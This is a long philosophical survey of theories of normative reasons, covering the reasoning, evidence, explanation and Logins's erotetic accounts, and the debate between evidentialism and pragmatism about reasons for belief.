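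In Eva Schmidt's counterexample, Henry ought to do his best in a biology exam, and for that reason he ought to study all Sunday. He wakes on Sunday with a hangover and no memory of the exam. He finds a note from his father telling him to study for it, concludes that he ought to study, and infers as the best explanation that he ought to do his best in the exam. The fact that he ought to study is thus evidence that he ought to do his best, but it isn't a reason to do his best. Instead, the fact that he ought to do his best is a reason to study. An effect can be evidence of its cause, and a derived duty can be evidence of its source, but reasons don't seem to run in that direction.

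Enabling conditions are a problem here, as they were for the Reasoning view. If you have promised to do something, learning that there is no reason against it makes it more likely that you ought to do it, but this hardly seems to be a reason to do it. Kearns and Star answer with the case of Bob, who becomes very depressed by the fact that he has no reason not to take antidepressants. That fact is a reason for him to take them. Logins points out that it is a reason because it depresses Bob, which helps explain why he ought to take the pills. The absence of opposing reasons does nothing similar in the promise case.

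There are also reasons that don't seem to be evidence. You see a toddler drowning in a pond, but a park employee lies and tells you it is only a hologram. The child's danger is still a reason to jump in, but you arguably no longer have evidence that you ought to. Kearns and Star could reply that the danger is still evidence in an objective sense, because it reliably indicates what you ought to do even if you can't tell.

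Logins uses this case to argue that defenders of the Evidence view must choose between two accounts of evidence. If evidence has to be able to guide the agent's reasoning, then a reason is something the agent could use in reasoning well about what to do. This makes the Evidence view a version of the Reasoning view, and the unnoticed fire is a problem for it too. If evidence can be objective and unavailable to the agent, the argument from deliberation no longer supports the Evidence view. Since that argument is a large part of the view's appeal, Logins concludes that the best form of the Evidence view is a version of the Reasoning view.

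The argument is more persuasive about the view's motivation than about its commitments. Kearns and Star say that evidence must be knowable, but in the relevant passage they require only that *someone* could have it. A passer-by can know that the building is on fire and that John doesn't believe it, and for her this is evidence that John ought to check. The trouble comes from their further claim that evidence about what an agent ought to do can help *that* agent reach the conclusion, but they could give up that claim.

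Logins adds that the two views differ little because a fitting action just is one that a person ought to do. This equivalence is doubtful for attitudes, since a true belief about the number of leaves on a tree would be fitting, but nobody ought to form one.

### Broome's weighing explanation

Explanation views reverse the order of definition by treating a reason as something that explains why a person ought to act. Someone who says that Karl ought to call his grandmother, when asked why, may answer that she is ill and he hasn't called for weeks. "Why ought he to call?" and "What reason is there for him to call?" seem to be requests for the same information. The best argument for the Explanation view is that it explains this similarity. "Reason" also means explanation when people discuss the reason why birds are migrating earlier, so the word need not have a separate meaning in the normative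 case.

Broome's version leaves "ought" undefined. According to Logins (2022) in *The Explanation View*, Broome first defines a *pro toto* reason as a whole explanation of why someone ought to F. If you ought to see Mr Reed because he is the best dentist around, then his being the best dentist is a pro toto reason to see him. The reason is normative only because it explains an ought, since explanation is not itself normative.

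This cannot be the whole account, since only what is the case has an explanation. When the accident outweighs your promise, it isn't true that you ought to go to the café, so nothing explains why you ought to. Broome therefore adds a definition of pro tanto reasons. He compares them to objects on a pair of scales. What explains why the scales tip to the left is that the objects in the left-hand pan together weigh more than those in the right. In a *weighing explanation* of an ought, considerations for F-ing play the part of the objects on one side and considerations against it the part of those on the other. A pro tanto reason to F is whatever plays the "for F" role in a weighing explanation of one of three things:

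- why one ought to F;
- why one ought not to F;
- why neither is the case.

Suppose a parent gets home from school and finds that the children have brought back another child's scarf. It is winter, so the other child may get cold, and this plays the "for" role in explaining whether the parent ought to go back. A late dinner plays the "against" role. If the parent ought to go back, the risk to the child outweighs the late dinner. If a snowstorm has closed the road and the parent ought to stay at home, that risk still plays the "for" role in the explanation, so it is still a reason to go back.

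On this view, the newspaper article is not a reason for the minister to resign, because it doesn't explain why she ought to. The fire John hasn't noticed can be a reason for him to check, because he doesn't have to be able to reason from it. We can also distinguish what explains something from its background conditions. For example, a struck match explains a fire, while oxygen is usually just a background condition. Similarly, the ability to keep a promise could be a background condition rather than a reason to keep it.

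Brunero doubts that this distinction is enough. A full explanation of why you ought to save a drowning toddler would mention that the rescue won't kill you or a hundred others, but those facts are not reasons to save her. We can leave them out in conversation, but Broome accepts that there is a complete explanation as well as shorter ones, and he counts anything that explains why you ought to F as a pro toto reason. The complete explanation would then be a pro toto reason with parts that nobody would offer as reasons.

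Another objection concerns double counting. The fact that Mr Reed is the best dentist fully explains why you ought to see him, but it is also weighed against his fees and the journey. It is therefore both a pro toto and a pro tanto reason, so you seem to have two reasons where there is one. Broome can reply that he does not weigh pro toto reasons against one another, so the fact is weighed only once. Kearns and Star's complaint is harder to answer. Explaining a whole verdict and counting towards one side in a weighing are quite different properties, and an account on which "reason" can mean either is less unified than one would like.

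The definition also seems to have the odd implication that outweighed reasons help explain why you ought not to do what they favour. For example, a friend has offered you a free house at the seaside and the weather is lovely, but you broke your leg three weeks ago and ought not to travel there. On Broome's account, the house and the weather play a role in explaining why you ought *not* to go. Logins, following Brunero, says that it would sound like a joke to explain why you ought not to go by saying that, for one thing, the weather is very nice.

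It does, but the comparison with scales suggests an answer. The objects in the lighter pan don't push the scales the way they tip, but they are part of the full explanation of why the scales tip that way, since it has to include the fact that they weigh less. Broome's definition requires only that a reason play a role in the explanation, and he can deny that each part of an explanation explains the result by itself.

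The remaining question is how to tell which role a consideration plays. Broome answers that, whenever you ought to F, the considerations on the winning side are the ones in favour of F-ing. Kearns and Star ask how anyone could recognise the winning considerations without already understanding what it is to count in favour of something. If no one can, the definition of a pro tanto reason is circular.

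Jacob Nebel defends a simpler formula, on which a normative reason to F is a reason why one ought to F. The obvious objection, which led Broome to compare reasons to weights on scales, is that when a reason to F is outweighed, one ought not to F, so it can't be a reason why one ought to F. Nebel replies that "a reason why" doesn't imply the truth of what follows it. Ordinary speech gives this some support, since people list reasons why a defendant is guilty alongside reasons why she is innocent, and these can't all explain a truth. Your promise can then be a reason why you ought to go to the café even though you ought to stay with the injured, and the same formula covers Mr Reed. But an explanation requires the truth of what it explains, so reasons why, in Nebel's sense, are not always explanations, and the proposal loses some of the content of the Explanation view while keeping its attractive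 wording. Logins reports Daniel Wodak's objection that it is then unclear what these reasons why are.

### Explaining why something would be good

One can also define a reason as something that explains why an action would be good in some respect, rather than why one ought to do it. An action can be good in one respect without being what one ought to do, so outweighed reasons no longer need a special definition. The free house explains why a seaside holiday would be good in one way, and it need not help explain why you ought to stay at home. This definition also leaves only one kind of reason, which removes the double counting.

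Stephen Finlay defends a version on which a reason explains why it would be good, to some degree, for someone to do something. He takes goodness to be relative to an end, and explains it in terms of probability. Using an umbrella is good for staying dry because it makes staying dry more likely. Put formally, doing *A* is good for an end *e*, given background information *b*, when

P(*e* | *A*, *b*) > P(*e* | not-*A*, *b*),

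where P(*e* | *A*, *b*) is the probability of *e* given *A* and *b*. A reason to do *A* is a fact that explains why this inequality holds. The fact that your children are hungry is a reason to cook because it explains why cooking would make it more likely that they eat properly. Which end and which information matter depends on the context of conversation.

Barry Maguire's version does not depend on context in that way. He holds that a reason, strictly speaking, is a fact of the form "F-ing would promote *S*", where *S* is a valuable state of affairs, and that this fact is a reason because F-ing would promote *S* and *S* is valuable. The facts people ordinarily cite as reasons are parts of a larger explanation. For example, Teresa drives to work and has a flat tyre, which partly explains why giving her a lift would get her there on time. Strictly, the reason to give her a lift is that it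 would get her there on time, and mentioning the tyre is a convenient way of pointing to that reason.

Both versions do well with cooking and lifts but have trouble with fear. A passenger in a plane that is about to crash has reason to be afraid, but her fear doesn't seem to promote anything good. It won't save her and may make her last minutes worse. The demon who threatens people into admiring him is the reverse case, because admiration would do a great deal of good but would not fit its object. Logins regards fitting attitudes as the main obstacle for value-based definitions.

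Finlay replies that attitudes have ends of their own, whatever the person who has them wants. The end of belief is commonly said to be truth, and evidence explains why a belief is likely to achieve it. Logins objects that this talk of ends is a metaphor. Saying that belief aims at truth means that a belief is *correct* only if it is true, and one does not promote a standard of correctness as one promotes staying dry. Appealing to such a standard also brings fittingness back into a theory meant to use only goodness. Finlay could describe the end of belief without normative words, as having true beliefs, and perhaps the end of fear as being afraid of things likely to cause harm. The passenger's fear would then achieve its end, but it would be "good" in a sense so remote from anything worth having that the definition would lose much of its appeal.

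Maguire accepts the consequence that facts that make fear or admiration fitting aren't reasons. Reasons come in degrees, they compete, and none settles anything alone, whereas he thinks a fact that makes an emotion fitting settles that it is fitting. You can be glad for a colleague who gets a promotion and disappointed for yourself, and neither feeling has to defeat the other.

David Faraci suggests that the difference lies in actions and emotions, not in the reasons for them. People often have to choose between actions, so reasons for action compete, but people can feel several emotions at once. When emotions conflict, the facts do seem to compete. A dragon's claws might not outweigh its claim that it only wants to be friends, but its claws and a murderous look together might. Logins adds that big teeth and erratic movements make a dog frightening only if such dogs bite, so these facts don't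 settle the matter alone either.

Maguire's position also separates cases that seem to belong together. On his view, the coming election is a reason to register to vote but not a reason to fear that things will get worse. Moreover, some reasons for emotions are not about fit. In an example of Robert Gordon's, Tom's wife said she would arrive in the early evening, so he worries that she was on the two o'clock flight. What she said makes his worry reasonable, even though it does not make the flight dangerous and his worrying promotes nothing valuable.

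### Deliberating and explaining

Two of the examples show how the families differ. If a reliable book tells you that you ought to eat cabbage, you can work out from this that you ought to, but the book's statement doesn't explain why. Beth's surprise party explains why she ought to go home, but she can't use it to work out that she should.

The Reasoning and Evidence views therefore do best on the deliberative role. They easily explain why undecided people look for reasons, but they have to count the book as giving a reason. An Evidence theorist who drops the requirement that evidence guide the agent can also count the party as giving a reason, but loses the argument from deliberation. The book plays no part in making it the case that you ought to eat cabbage, and neither view captures this.

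The Explanation view captures this, and easily accommodates the case of Beth's party. But a person in doubt doesn't yet know what she ought to do, so she isn't looking for an explanation of it. Logins adopts Kearns and Star's complaint that Broome's account looks backward, from a known ought to what explains it, while deliberation looks forward. Explanation theorists can reply that the same facts often serve both purposes. Someone who learns that cabbage is good for digestion can use this fact to decide what to eat, and it also explains why she ought to eat cabbage. The reply is fair for most everyday reasons, but it makes their usefulness in deliberation a frequent by-product of their role in explanation.

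Defenders of each definition can reclassify the awkward example, saying that the book is only evidence or that the party only explains why going home would be good. The claim about the book seems easier to accept. Few people would insist that a sentence in a book counts in favour of eating cabbage once they know about the cabbage's effects, whereas Beth will probably agree, when she learns about the party afterwards, that it was a reason to come home. This favours explanation over reasoning as an account of which facts are reasons, though it doesn't favour the value-based versions, which still have to account for fear. Logins tries to keep both roles by defining reasons as answers to the question why one should do something.

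## Reasons as answers to the question why one should

Logins holds that the Reasoning view and the Explanation view are each right about some reasons and wrong to generalise to all of them. On his own proposal, the Erotetic view, a reason is an appropriate answer to the question why someone should do something. ("Erotetic" comes from the Greek word for a question.) Logins (2022), in *New Proposal*, starts from six requirements that philosophers place on a theory of normative reasons, often without stating them:

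1. It should count as reasons all and only the considerations that are reasons.
2. It should distinguish normative from motivating reasons and explain the connection between them.
3. It should cover beliefs, fears and other attitudes as well as actions.
4. It should be economical. Other things being equal, a theory with fewer entities and principles is better.
5. It should respect the use of reasons as a common currency for stating and comparing normative claims. For example, people can describe a moral duty as what one has most moral reason to do, even if they don't think reasons are more basic than duties.
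6. It should make sense of the fact that reasons can be stronger or weaker, combine with one another and outweigh one another.

The requirement to count all and only genuine reasons is hard to apply, because people's judgements about what is a reason may already reflect the theory they favour. Logins relies on the ordinary sense that something counts in favour of a response. He thinks both the Reasoning view and the Explanation view fail by that test.

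Logins thinks there are two kinds of normative reasons, and that both deserve the name because they answer the same question. He accepts that no single kind of thing does everything philosophers expect of a reason, but he doesn't conclude that there are no normative reasons.

### Two ways of asking why

Pamela Hieronymi proposed in 2005 that a reason is "a consideration that bears on a question". She thought the phrase "counts in favour" is ambiguous in the cases that trouble the reasons-first view. The demon's threat, for instance, bears on whether it would be useful to admire him, but not on whether he is admirable. For Hieronymi, the question is always one that a person tries to settle by reasoning. Logins keeps the link to questions but drops the restriction to reasoning.

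He combines this with an observation about arguments from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately. Someone who asks "Why are dolphins not fish?" may accept that they aren't and want an explanation, such as how swimming mammals evolved. Or they may doubt it and want an argument, such as that dolphins aren't cold-blooded or that biologists have shown this.

Most philosophers of science also distinguish explanations from arguments. Logins cites Wesley Salmon's point that a sound argument that dolphins are not fish stays sound if we add the premise that seven is a prime number. Adding the same sentence to an explanation of why dolphins are not fish makes the explanation worse, because part of it now explains nothing. This contrast holds only for irrelevant additions, because a relevant truth can also spoil good reasoning. For example, learning that Tweety is a penguin spoils the inference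 from Tweety's being a bird to Tweety's being able to fly. Logins relies on this when he discusses weight.

On the Erotetic view, a fact is a reason for someone to F if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- It is all or part of an appropriate answer to "Why ought this person to F?" when the questioner wants an explanation.
- It is an appropriate premise in good reasoning that answers this question when the questioner wants an argument.

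A request for an explanation presupposes that the person ought to F, since only facts have explanations, while a request for an argument leaves this open. Logins calls the reasons that answer these requests "normative explanatory reasons" and "normative reasoning reasons", respectively. Normative explanatory reasons are easy to confuse with explanatory reasons in the usual sense, which explain why someone acted rather than why they ought to act. "Explaining reasons" and "premise reasons" are shorter and clearer names.

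There can be a reason even if nobody asks the question. Logins is concerned with questions and answers as abstract patterns, much as McHugh and Way are concerned with patterns of reasoning. If a child is drowning in a pond, "Why jump into the pond?" has an appropriate answer, even if the only person nearby hasn't noticed the child and nobody is wondering what that person should do. The question must be about the person whose reason it is, but anyone could ask or answer it.

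Logins also has to explain why reasons answer only "why" questions. "Where should we eat?" is also about what people should do, yet "at the new ramen place" is not a reason. He replies that such questions usually ask for the details of an existing ought, whereas "why" questions ask what supports or explains it. Alternatively, one could treat "Where should we eat?" as short for a series of questions about why one should eat at one place rather than another.

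### Soup and soldiers

Logins buys soup for his children's dinner. Suppose someone accepts that the children ought to eat it and asks what makes this so. Logins would answer that he chose and bought the soup. His authority over what they have for dinner is a background condition, as is the fact that soup does them no harm. Another appropriate answer would be that there is nothing else in the house. But he thinks the fact that soup is healthy would not explain why they ought to eat it, because kale is healthy too.

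Now suppose the children doubt that they ought to eat the soup. It is then better to answer that soup contains vegetables and is good for them than that their father bought it. They could reason from the health benefit, together with a desire to be healthy, to eating the soup, but the purchase does not support the claim that they ought to eat it. On Logins's account, the health benefit is therefore a premise reason and the purchase is an explaining reason.

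His army case has the same structure. A general has ordered soldiers to go north. If they accept that they ought to go, the order explains why. If they question the general's authority, the order won't persuade them, but they may be persuaded by the fact that going north will surprise the enemy and put the army in a better position to win.

The soup case is less clear than Logins suggests. The health benefit doesn't explain why the children ought to eat soup rather than kale, but it isn't an argument for that choice either. It does seem both to support their eating soup at all and to help explain why they should. Schmidt (2024), in *Comment on Logins*, also counts it as an explaining reason. She argues that if Logins had bought something very unhealthy, his buying it would not have made it permissible for the children to eat it, so the fact that the soup is healthy helps explain why they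 may eat it.

A case of belief separates the two readings better. If it is raining, that fact may explain why you ought to believe that it is raining, assuming that beliefs ought to be true. But it is useless as an argument for someone who doubts that it is raining. That person needs evidence, such as the drops you can see through the window. So the fact that it is raining is an explaining reason to believe that it is, but not a premise reason.

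### The earlier counterexamples

The Erotetic view allows for reasons that the Reasoning view excludes. For example, the fire John hasn't noticed and Beth's surprise party both count as explaining reasons.

The view also avoids two problems for Broome, because all of Logins's explaining reasons explain what someone ought to do, and none has a role in a weighing explanation. The fact that Mr Reed is the best dentist therefore doesn't count twice, and the lovely weather at the seaside doesn't have to help explain why someone with a broken leg ought to stay at home.

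Logins relies on the word "appropriate" to deal with enabling conditions. Your ability to meet a friend for lunch can be a premise in good reasoning, but mentioning it would seldom convince anyone that you ought to go, so it is seldom an appropriate answer. But if several people have promised to come and everyone but you is ill, your ability to go means that you lack the excuse the others have, and it may then be a reason for you to go.

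Logins argues that defenders of the Reasoning view cannot use this solution. Adding a true premise about an ability doesn't make good reasoning bad, but whether an answer is appropriate always depends on what the questioner wants to know and already accepts.

But it is unclear what makes an answer appropriate. In his review of the book, Daniel Drucker illustrates the request for an argument with an example in which someone asks why they ought to help a starving child and is told that the Pope called it a duty. Finlay, by contrast, takes Logins to deny that such testimony is a reason. Logins's criticism of the Evidence view supports Finlay's reading, since Logins denies there that a newspaper report that a minister ought to resign is a reason for her to resign. Yet the Pope's word could easily convince a doubting Catholic, so if Logins wants to exclude it, he needs a test of appropriateness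 other than whether the answer would convince the questioner.

### What explanations and arguments have in common

Drucker thinks the Erotetic view is the best available, but he doubts that Logins has explained the two readings fully enough. Suppose someone predicts that the American politician Matt Gaetz will one day be Speaker of the House. A shocked listener who asks why needs evidence, perhaps the word of a guru who has never been wrong. A listener who asks why but already accepts the prediction would rather hear about the politics of House Republicans.

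But the word "why" doesn't feel ambiguous, and it would be strange if it just happened to call for two unrelated things. Drucker therefore expects arguments and explanations to be varieties of one thing, as poker and gin rummy are both card games. He suspects that explanations are a special kind of argument. Salmon's point doesn't rule this out, because explanations may have to meet standards that other arguments don't, just as a good hand in poker may be a bad one in gin rummy.

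Drucker also asks why this way of dividing up answers matters more than others. A group of Christians discussing why God allows suffering will only accept answers that fit their faith, but nobody would conclude that answers acceptable to Christians are a separate kind of reason. Logins could reply that explanations and arguments correspond to the deontic and deliberative roles of reasons, which matter whatever people are discussing. This is a good reply, but it bases the distinction mostly on the two roles and rather little on the question "why". Ralph Wedgwood draws a similar distinction without relying on questions. He separates concepts of reasons that explain normative facts from concepts of reasons that would motivate an ideal agent. Logins thinks the two proposals may be compatible, and that his own adds an account of what the two kinds of reasons share.

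Finlay, whose value-based definition Logins criticised, thinks "why" has only one reading. In *Why Reasons Are Explanations*, Finlay (2024) remarks that he and others had already identified normative reasons with answers to "why" questions, but he rejects the claim that some of these answers are not explanations.

A question can serve different purposes without having different meanings. These purposes also don't match the questioner's doubts as neatly as Logins suggests. Descartes looked for a proof that God exists while denying that God's existence needed one. Someone unsure whether Beth should go home can settle the matter by learning about the party, and the party also explains why she should.

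On Finlay's account, "Why go north?" can be short for "Why should I go north?" or for "Why should I *think* that I should go north?" Both are requests for explanations, but of different things. This fits the newspaper case well. The article explains why one should think that the minister ought to resign, so it is a reason for that belief, but it doesn't explain why she ought to resign.

Finlay suspects that testimony and enabling conditions seem inappropriate as answers because a "why" question is a request for an explanation. If he is right, Logins avoids the counterexamples to the Reasoning view only by relying on the Explanation view. Finlay also worries that Logins's two kinds of reasons have no more in common than nephrite and jadeite, two minerals that people call "jade".

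Logins does, however, need premise reasons to account for outweighed reasons. An outweighed promise doesn't explain why you ought to keep it, so on the Erotetic view it is still a reason only because it is a premise in good reasoning. Finlay doesn't need premise reasons here because, on his view, the promise explains why keeping it would be good in one respect. The choice between the two views therefore depends partly on whether explanations of value can account for all outweighed reasons, including reasons for attitudes.

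Some object that explanations come too late for people who are still deciding. Finlay replies that people normally find out what they ought to do from the facts that make it so. He adds that deliberation often begins before there is any "why" question to ask. Someone who notices a threat must think of something to do about it before they can ask, "Why do that?" Since every reason is a reason *for* some option, Finlay tentatively concludes that facts first guide people to options without being thought of as reasons. This is a problem for any theory on which deliberation begins with a search for reasons, including theories that treat reasons as premises.

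### Facts that both explain and persuade

Rotkale (2023) argues in *Distinguishing Normative Reasons in Logins' Erotetic Theory* that one can reinterpret Logins's examples so that the same fact both explains and serves as a premise. The army case is easy to reinterpret. Soldiers who accept the general's authority can reason from the order to going north, and the advantage of surprise can help explain why they ought to go. Rotkale also argues that a fact supposedly fit only for explaining need not be a good explanation.

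Logins (2023) defends the view against her in *Reasons Still Answer Questions*, and he later answered Finlay and Schmidt in *Replies to Fassio, Schleifer McCormick, Finlay, and Schmidt*. His chapter already allows for some overlap between explaining and supporting. For example, a promise to go to a party explains why one ought to go and is also a premise one could reason from. But explaining and supporting still differ, and the objection would be more damaging if every fact that did one also did the other.

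Schmidt thinks this is very nearly true in one direction, because people can normally use whatever explains a fact to discover that fact. For example, water freezes at 0°C because its molecules form a crystalline structure at that temperature, and someone who knew about the structure could infer that water freezes then. Schmidt sees no reason why facts about what one ought to do should be different. She accepts that the surprise party and the unnoticed fire are exceptions, but regards them as rare cases in which the agent's beliefs interfere. In the other direction, she agrees with Logins that many facts indicate what one ought to do without making it so.

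This casts doubt on Logins's claim that the two kinds of reasons are *fundamentally* distinct. But the Reasoning view still fails as a definition, because even a rare exception refutes one. Schmidt accepts this too.

### How much a reason weighs

Logins explains outweighing in terms of defeat, as Way does. A promise to go to a restaurant with a friend outweighs the enjoyment of watching television at home because the promise defeats the reasoning for staying in. When two reasons support the same action, the weightier is the one whose support is harder for further considerations to defeat.

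Logins criticised the Reasoning view for leaving weight largely unexplained, and the same criticism applies to his own Erotetic view. It ranks some reasons by weight but doesn't explain how much weightier one is than another, or how several weak reasons combine to outweigh a strong one.

Logins denies that explaining reasons have weight. Suppose the building is on fire and John's favourite ice cream is in the fridge, but he doesn't know either fact. If he ought to check the building and not the fridge, the ice cream doesn't explain anything he ought to do, so there is no explaining reason for the fire to outweigh. Logins thinks this is the right result, because people compare reasons to help them decide what to do when they are unsure, and someone who asks for an explanation already accepts what the person ought to do.

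This leaves out some reasons. Suppose Beth is on her way home to the surprise party when she witnesses a serious accident, and she ought to stay and help. The party no longer explains why she ought to go home, because she no longer ought to. She can't reason from it either. The party is therefore neither an explaining reason nor a premise reason. But it seems to count in favour of going home just as much as it did before the accident.

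Schmidt argues more directly that explaining reasons have weight. In Schmidt's example, Priya is investigating a murder. The butler's fingerprints are on the weapon, he has no alibi and he is a convinced pacifist, but Priya doesn't believe any of this. Schmidt counts Priya's disbelief as part of each of the three facts, so she can't reason from them. Even so, the fingerprints and the missing alibi together give her a stronger reason to focus on the butler than either does alone, and his pacifism weakens the case for doing so. Such comparisons make sense even though they can't help Priya deliberate. Weight therefore seems to matter to what one ought to do, and not only to how one works it out.

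A similar difficulty arises when reasons are evenly matched. Homer has equally good reasons to stay at home and to go out, so there is nothing he ought to do, and an explaining reason has nothing to explain. Schmidt suggests that Logins should also count answers to the question why someone is *permitted* to do something. This would give Homer explaining reasons for both options, but it seems to count too many facts as reasons. For example, the fact that a beach is public explains why you may walk there, but it is hardly a reason to go for a walk.

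If explaining reasons have weight, one must also ask how they compare with premise reasons. Gerhard's partner has cheated on him and made sure that he doesn't believe it. Her cheating explains why he ought to leave her. But a highly reliable friend tells him that his partner would never cheat, and he could reason well from this to staying. Schmidt considers three verdicts. The first is that Gerhard does something he ought not to do whichever he chooses, but such cases are common, and it is implausible that they are all dilemmas. The second is that the two facts together settle what he ought to do, but it is hard to see how to weigh them, since he can't reason from the cheating and the friend's assurance doesn't explain what he ought to do. The third is that he may do either, which fits badly with defining reasons in terms of what one *ought* to do.

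Schmidt would rather deny that every answer to a request for an argument is a reason. The friend's assurance would then be evidence about what Gerhard ought to do, but not a reason for him to stay. Logins could similarly call the assurance an inappropriate answer, although it is the sort of thing that would convince Gerhard if he were in doubt.

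## Reasons for belief

In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, a dictator has kidnapped thousands of innocent people and plans to execute them. He will spare them if, and only if, you disbelieve that he is evil. Suppose he can tell what you really think, so pretending won't help. The kidnappings are strong evidence that he is evil, so you have excellent reason to believe it. But disbelieving it would save thousands of lives, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a reason to do so.

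To disbelieve a claim is to take it to be false. You could also suspend judgment, which here means taking a neutral stance on the claim rather than just having no opinion.

Reasons to believe something are *epistemic* if they bear on whether it is true, and *practical* if they concern the benefits, drawbacks or moral importance of believing it. Evidentialists hold that only epistemic considerations can be reasons for belief, while pragmatists hold that practical considerations can be too. Moderate pragmatists accept both kinds, but radical pragmatists think that all reasons for belief are ultimately practical. The dispute goes back to the nineteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*, W. K. Clifford held that we are always obliged to have sufficient evidence for our beliefs, and William James defended a more permissive view in 1896.

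Evidentialists can treat the hostages' lives as Parfit treated the demon's threat, as a reason to *want* to disbelieve that the dictator is evil, or to make yourself disbelieve it, perhaps with a hypnotist's help. Both sides can therefore agree that you should go to the hypnotist. They disagree about whether the hostages' lives are a reason for the disbelief itself.

### Deliberation and truth

Nishi Shah's argument for evidentialism starts from what happens when people deliberate. Bradley (2023), in *Reasons for Belief in Context*, reconstructs it like this:

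1. A reason to believe something must be able to guide deliberation about whether to believe it.
2. Only evidence can guide such deliberation.
3. So only evidence can be a reason to believe something.

If you ask yourself whether the dictator is evil, you think about the kidnappings. The thought that the hostages will live if you answer "no" doesn't help you answer.

Thomas Kelly supports the second premise with the story of an agnostic who decides that she would be better off believing in God. She takes up religious rituals, seeks out believers and eventually comes to believe. Then a despot who persecutes believers seizes power. She sees that her belief has become a liability, but she doesn't give it up. If the despot had seized power earlier, she would have abandoned her attempt to believe. Kelly concludes that she based the attempt on the expected benefits of believing, but didn't base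 the belief itself on them.

Some pragmatists, including Miriam Schleifer McCormick, deny the second premise and hold that people can believe things for practical reasons. Kelly's story describes how a believer would typically react, so it can't show that nobody could believe something for a practical reason. One can also deny the first premise. Beth's surprise party seems to be a reason for her to go home even though it can't guide her, and anyone who accepts this needs a special argument that reasons for *belief* must be able to guide people.

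Another argument appeals to the connection between belief and truth. A belief is correct if and only if it is true, and a reason to believe something explains why the belief is likely to be correct. Only evidence explains why a belief is likely to be true, so only evidence can be a reason for belief. Bradley rejects the assumption that truth is the only standard for belief. On his view, we can also assess a belief by how well it serves a practical goal, such as saving the hostages.

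Radical pragmatists can accept that truth makes beliefs correct and still deny that correctness settles what to believe. Maguire and Woods (2019), in *The Game of Belief*, compare the standards of belief to the rules of a game. A parent playing chess may have good reason to make a bad move so that their child can win. Similarly, disbelieving that the dictator is evil would be incorrect, but it might still be what you ought to do. The comparison works only if the standards of belief, like those of a game, have no authority of their own, which evidentialists deny.

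### Treating belief like action

Stephanie Leary compares Joseph, who would be happier if he exercised, with Mary, who would be happier if she believed in God. The benefit to Joseph is clearly a reason for him to exercise. If the same benefit isn't a reason for Mary to believe, evidentialists must explain what makes belief different.

Susanna Rinard, a radical pragmatist, makes a more general case for treating belief like action. She argues that everyone already accepts practical reasons for action, so it is simpler to extend them to belief than to add another kind of reason. She also thinks that if we look to rationality for guidance, it should give a single answer about what to believe. In *Against the New Evidentialists* (2015), she holds that a consideration is never a reason for a belief purely because it is evidence for that belief. On this view, the kidnappings give you reason to believe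 that the dictator is evil only to the extent that a true belief about him would be useful. Here that belief would be disastrous, so you should disbelieve that he is evil.

Opponents deny that belief and action are similar enough to be treated alike, or that the view's simplicity outweighs its drawbacks. Rinard accepts that with the right incentives it could be rational to believe a contradiction. An example from Bradley poses a more ordinary difficulty. If you overhear how a film ends before you see it, you have good reason to believe what you heard, although you would much rather not know. Rinard can reply that following the evidence is generally useful, but that doesn't explain why you have a reason to follow it here, when doing so only spoils the film.

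The size of the stakes gives pragmatism much of its appeal. It seems callous to say that thousands of lives are no reason to disbelieve that the dictator is evil. Rinard gives a less extreme case, in which a patient has about a 20 per cent chance of recovery if she believes she will survive and about a 5 per cent chance if she doesn't. The difference seems to be a good reason for her to believe she will survive, even though it isn't evidence that she will. Evidentialists reply that the stakes can favour only the act of acquiring the belief, not the belief itself. They add that the two are easy to confuse, because acquiring a belief results in having it.

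High stakes can also affect how much evidence you need for a belief. If a guest has a severe nut allergy, you may need better evidence than usual before believing that a cake contains no nuts. In *Reasons and Belief*, Fogal distinguishes this idea, known as pragmatic encroachment, from the claim that practical considerations are themselves reasons for belief. Encroachment doesn't help the hostages, because they are endangered by your believing the truth, not by your making a mistake.

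Examples have not settled the matter. Both sides discuss an athlete whose evidence suggests she will not do well, but who would perform better if she believed she would. Rinard thinks this benefit is a good reason for her to believe it. Kelly thinks she is rational if she follows the evidence, and that her rationality is part of her problem. These views are compatible if what she can rationally believe differs from what she has reason to believe, which is roughly how Logins tries to reconcile the two sides.

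### Balanced evidence and balanced benefits

Suppose a dictator has kidnapped people, and their lives depend on your believing that he is not evil. Moderate pragmatists think that the kidnappings are a reason to believe that he is evil and that the hostages' lives are a reason to disbelieve it, so they have to explain how the two reasons combine. In *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, Berker (2018) argues that there is no plausible explanation, because the two kinds of reason behave so differently when they are balanced.

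Suppose two equally reliable friends have counted the books in an office. One tells you that the number is odd and the other that it is even. You should suspend judgment rather than pick one answer to believe. Now suppose that you have no evidence either way, but someone offers you $1,000 to believe that the number is odd and $1,000 to disbelieve it. If there are practical reasons for belief, they permit you to do either, but not to suspend judgment, because then you get nothing. Berker says that epistemic reasons for belief balance *prohibitively*, while practical reasons balance *permissively*.

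Berker's explanation is that what people call practical reasons for belief are really reasons to act in ways that bring about the belief. When the reasons for two actions are equally strong, either action is normally permissible.

Moderate pragmatists can't accept this explanation, and the obvious alternatives fail. For example, it isn't enough to add up all the reasons for each attitude and compare the totals, because two equally reliable friends and two equal bribes could produce the same totals, even though you should suspend judgment in only one of these cases.

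A more popular proposal is that practical reasons matter only as tie-breakers, when the evidence is balanced. Berker replies that balanced evidence requires you to suspend judgment, so a practical reason to believe would have to override that requirement, not break a tie. The strength of the balanced evidence also still matters. If your friends disagree about whether the number of books is odd and someone offers you $1,000 to suspend judgment, an offer of one cent more to believe that it's odd shouldn't change your mind. An extra million dollars might, and the better your friends are at counting, the more money it should take. Tie-breaking also wouldn't save the hostages, because the evidence about the dictator isn't balanced.

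*A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* (Quanbeck and Worsnip 2025) defends a more cautious view, on which practical considerations affect which attitude you ought to hold only when the evidence permits more than one, so they never override the evidence. But the evidence about the dictator presumably permits only the belief that he is evil, so the hostages' lives would still make no difference to what you ought to believe.

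One could also decline to combine the reasons and say only that you ought epistemically to believe that the dictator is evil and ought practically to disbelieve it. Berker then asks why epistemic reasons balance prohibitively. Their being epistemic can't be the whole explanation, because if two libraries are equally good places to learn about impeachment, your epistemic reasons permit you to go to either. How reasons balance therefore seems to depend on whether they are reasons for belief or for action. Alleged practical reasons for belief balance like reasons for action, as Berker's explanation predicts.

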